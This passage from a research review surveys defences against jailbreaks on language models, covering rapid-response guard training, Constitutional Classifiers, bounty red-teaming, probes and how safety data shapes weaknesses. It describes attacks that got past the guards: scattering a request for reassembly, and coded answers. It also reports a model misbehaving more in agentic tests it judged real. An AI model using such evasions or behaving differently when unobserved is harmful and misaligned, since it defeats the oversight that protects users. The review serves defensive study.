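Most of the experiments so far used small open models and attacks fixed in advance. Companies that release models train on much larger datasets, and attackers change methods when one stops working. Evidence from released models and deployed defences is more realistic but harder to interpret, because developers keep most of their training data private and usually change several things at once.

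### Responding after an attack appears

A developer who can't cover every attack in advance could watch for new ones and respond quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies. They gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, covering many different harmful requests, and they trained the defence on these variants and an equal number of ordinary user prompts.

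The best of five defences fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a guard model that reads each prompt before the chat model does. With one example of each attack strategy, this defence reduced attack success across three chat models by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies. The reduction was 93.6% on unseen variants of those strategies, such as a longer version or a different encoding.

The average attack success rate over both tests was 12% when the guard trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. The researchers repeated the smaller training sets until they were as large as the full one, so the improvement must have come from having more distinct examples. This is one of the cleaner tests of variety, although the variants differed in both wording and harmful request, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

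The strength of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced attack success by about 40%, though the improvement between them was uneven. The other four defences gained little from a stronger model. The training worked even though many of the variants were poor copies that had lost either the harmful request or the original trick.

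One of the weaker defences used text-matching patterns that a language model had written to fit the known attacks. With one example per strategy, these patterns reduced attack success more than 15-fold on the strategies they were written for, but they lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than the fine-tuned guard did. The guard had evidently learned something more general than the wording of its examples. However, every strategy in the test also appeared in training in some form, so the guard may have learned only the general features of those six strategies. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would show whether it could recognize an unfamiliar one.

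Fine-tuning made the guard refuse only slightly more ordinary prompts. But the ordinary prompts in training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of chat logs, and the researchers did not add harmless prompts that resembled the attacks. A guard that blocked every encoded message, including harmless ones, could have done well on this test.

The simulation also assumes that the developer notices a successful attack soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues note that this approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges with a model, but may be inadequate when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

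### Guards trained from written categories

For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic instead tries to cover one narrow area thoroughly before an attack occurs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a written list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Automated steps then translate, paraphrase or recast them as known kinds of jailbreak, sometimes combining several changes. One guard is trained on the resulting prompts and another on the responses. In use, the second guard checks each response while the chat model is writing it.

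These guards are narrow by design. The constitution for chemical weapons lists other crimes among the things to let through, so the guard is trained to allow a request about counterfeiting money. Guards trained on general harm did badly on new kinds of failure, so there is little reason to expect a narrow guard to catch them.

At a fixed false-alarm rate, guards caught substantially more jailbreaks as the training set grew, and generally caught more as the number of transformations increased. The experiment on transformations always used a quarter of the full training data, so its gains probably came from variety rather than amount. Larger guards also did better.

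Including examples generated from the harmless categories helped the guard catch harmful prompts, improving robustness by more than 40% even though the comparison guard had trained on a general pool of harmless text. The likely reason is that when a guard gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which lets more harmful prompts through. Performance also fell when the researchers removed any one of three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and crimes outside chemistry.

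Even so, false alarms remained common near the boundary between harmless and harmful questions. The guards flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger guards did better on such questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the false alarms come partly from a poor understanding of chemistry.

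Guards that started from a purely pretrained model did better than guards that started from a model with ordinary safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier training had taught the model a broad notion of harm, treating all discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, which conflicted with the narrower definition in the constitution.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. No report contained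 fully detailed answers to more than five.

This was an impressive result, but the early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and refusing that much makes attacks much easier to block. Some of the most successful participants got their scores by exploiting the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points.

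The researchers later replayed a sample of the attacks to compare the layers of defence. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary safety training. Adding the prompt guard reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the response guard reduced it further to 0.5%. The participants had been trying to get past a model with ordinary safety training, so the sample probably understates how much that training helps against less determined users.

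An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by just 0.38 percentage points. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts disguised in ways absent from its training data, and the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. They chose the guard's thresholds partly to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, which may slightly inflate this result. The attacks were also generated automatically and did not adapt to the guards.

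The guard that checks responses did better on the new disguises than on the familiar ones. The new disguises changed the prompts, but many of the answers may still have resembled those in training. Some disguises also made the chat model write more unusual answers, which were easier to flag. The guard's better performance on new disguises fits the results from unlearning, in which training on harmful answers protected models from many different disguises.

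### The attacks that got through

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that later defeated the separate guards. One scattered a harmful request through harmless material and had the chat model reassemble it. The other had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could understand it without seeing the prompt.

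The second kind shows a limit to what more training data can do. Suppose a customer and the bookshop's model agree to refer to each suspect as a vegetable. A guard that reads only the reply "It was the turnip" can't tell that the reply gives away an ending, however many replies it has trained on, because the information it needs is in the prompt.

Anthropic therefore switched to a single guard that reads the response together with the prompt. The researchers reused the existing prompt guard without special training for the new role. They then had people attack this system and two successors that need less compute, with eight target questions each time. The table counts attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight.

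| System | Attempts | Successful attacks | Successes per million attempts | Refusals of user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One guard for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first row shows how much the early version's resistance to attack depended on refusing so often. When the threshold was set to a level real users could tolerate, attackers found four strategies for getting answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each strategy.

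Reading the prompt and response together probably helped, but the counts are too small to say how much. If the first two systems had been equally robust, the second would have had two or fewer of the 15 successes about a quarter of the time. The new guard was also a larger model than the old response guard. In the last row, one more success would have doubled the rate.

A failure to find universal jailbreaks in such a programme is not strong evidence that none exist. Participants found none for the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system produced no universal jailbreak, but outside experts could still find one.

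Attacks that get past the guards can also make the chat model less useful to the attacker. Two of the attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between these two scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

The probe in the final system reuses activations that the chat model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra compute. It was trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more examples did not improve it, whereas the fine-tuned guards in the earlier study had continued to improve with more data. On about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never appeared in the training data, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a separately trained guard.

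One explanation is that the chat model already represents most of the information the probe needs, so the probe only has to learn to locate it. A simple classifier also has few parameters, which alone would make it stop improving sooner. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guard did, so it may have been detecting something closer to dangerous-looking science than to harm.

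### Gaps left by a particular dataset

If safety training taught a general concept of harm, models trained on different good safety datasets should have much the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the safety data and keeping almost everything else about the training the same.

The measure is the same correlation as in their main experiment, which shows how closely two models' non-refusal rates agree from one jailbreak to the next. Each rate comes from only 20 responses, so they corrected for sampling noise:

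corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how consistent each model's results are from one set of 20 responses to another. If both are 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

The original recipe had 110,800 safety examples, almost half of them from WildJailbreak. The researchers replaced them all with the same number of examples from other public datasets, including the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. They did this for three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

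| What the two models share | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written HarmBench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Pretraining run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Replacing the safety data had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than repeating the pretraining did, but almost all of that effect was on prompts from WildJailbreak. On those prompts, one model's results would predict about 15% of the variation in the results of a model with different safety data (0.390²), compared with 73% for two pretraining runs that shared their safety data. On the human-written jailbreaks, replacing the safety data had a slightly smaller effect than repeating the pretraining.

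Training on WildJailbreak seems to leave a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that shows up mainly on WildJailbreak's own test prompts. A form of lookup, in which the model matches prompts to similar training examples, would produce this pattern. When developers test a model on prompts from the same source as its training data, the gaps they find may therefore reflect the dataset more than the model's general response to jailbreaks.

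The correlations don't show which safety data was better, but the models with the replacement data were more resistant. On average, the judge counted 25% of their responses as non-refusals, compared with 49% for the original recipe. The judge often misclassified refusals as compliance, so the size of this difference is uncertain. WildJailbreak's harmless examples also teach models to answer some prompts that look like jailbreaks, so removing them may simply have made the models more cautious.

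The researchers split the results by source only after seeing them, and they tried only one replacement. They removed two other datasets along with WildJailbreak, so its examples may not account for the whole change. But some of the removed prompts still appeared in the later preference training, which probably reduced the difference between the two groups of models.

### From chat to agents

Most safety data still consists of chat, so it matters whether good behaviour there carries over when developers use models as agents.

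Anthropic reports that training on conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced harmful actions in its workplace tests to zero. It describes the result as surprising because the training data contained only chat, while in the tests the model used tools on its own. These conversations were also about 28 times as token-efficient as training data that nearly copied the test.

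A model with a measured rate of zero may still misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in 300 trials, and a 37% chance in 100.

The tests are controlled simulations, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. In one experiment, the model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Training could therefore lower the measured rate of misbehaviour by making a model better at recognizing tests, without making it safer in real use. The advice conversations are less likely than the near-copies to have had this effect, because they did not resemble the test scenarios.

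Released models provide weaker evidence than these experiments do. Anthropic says its models' alignment has improved substantially since Claude Opus 4.5, but it also changed other training data, the reinforcement learning environments and the rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the advice conversations.

Safety training has not always carried over so well. Before turning to guards, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on attacks that had succeeded in red teaming. In preliminary experiments, the improvement did not reliably transfer to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. Moving from text to code is a smaller change than moving from giving advice to using tools.

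The responses may explain the difference, since the advice conversations worked well only when they followed Claude's constitution closely, whereas training on successful attacks mainly corrects particular failures. But the two efforts also involved different models and kinds of harm. A direct comparison would train one copy of the same model on each kind of data, then test both copies on harmful requests and on their own conduct as agents.
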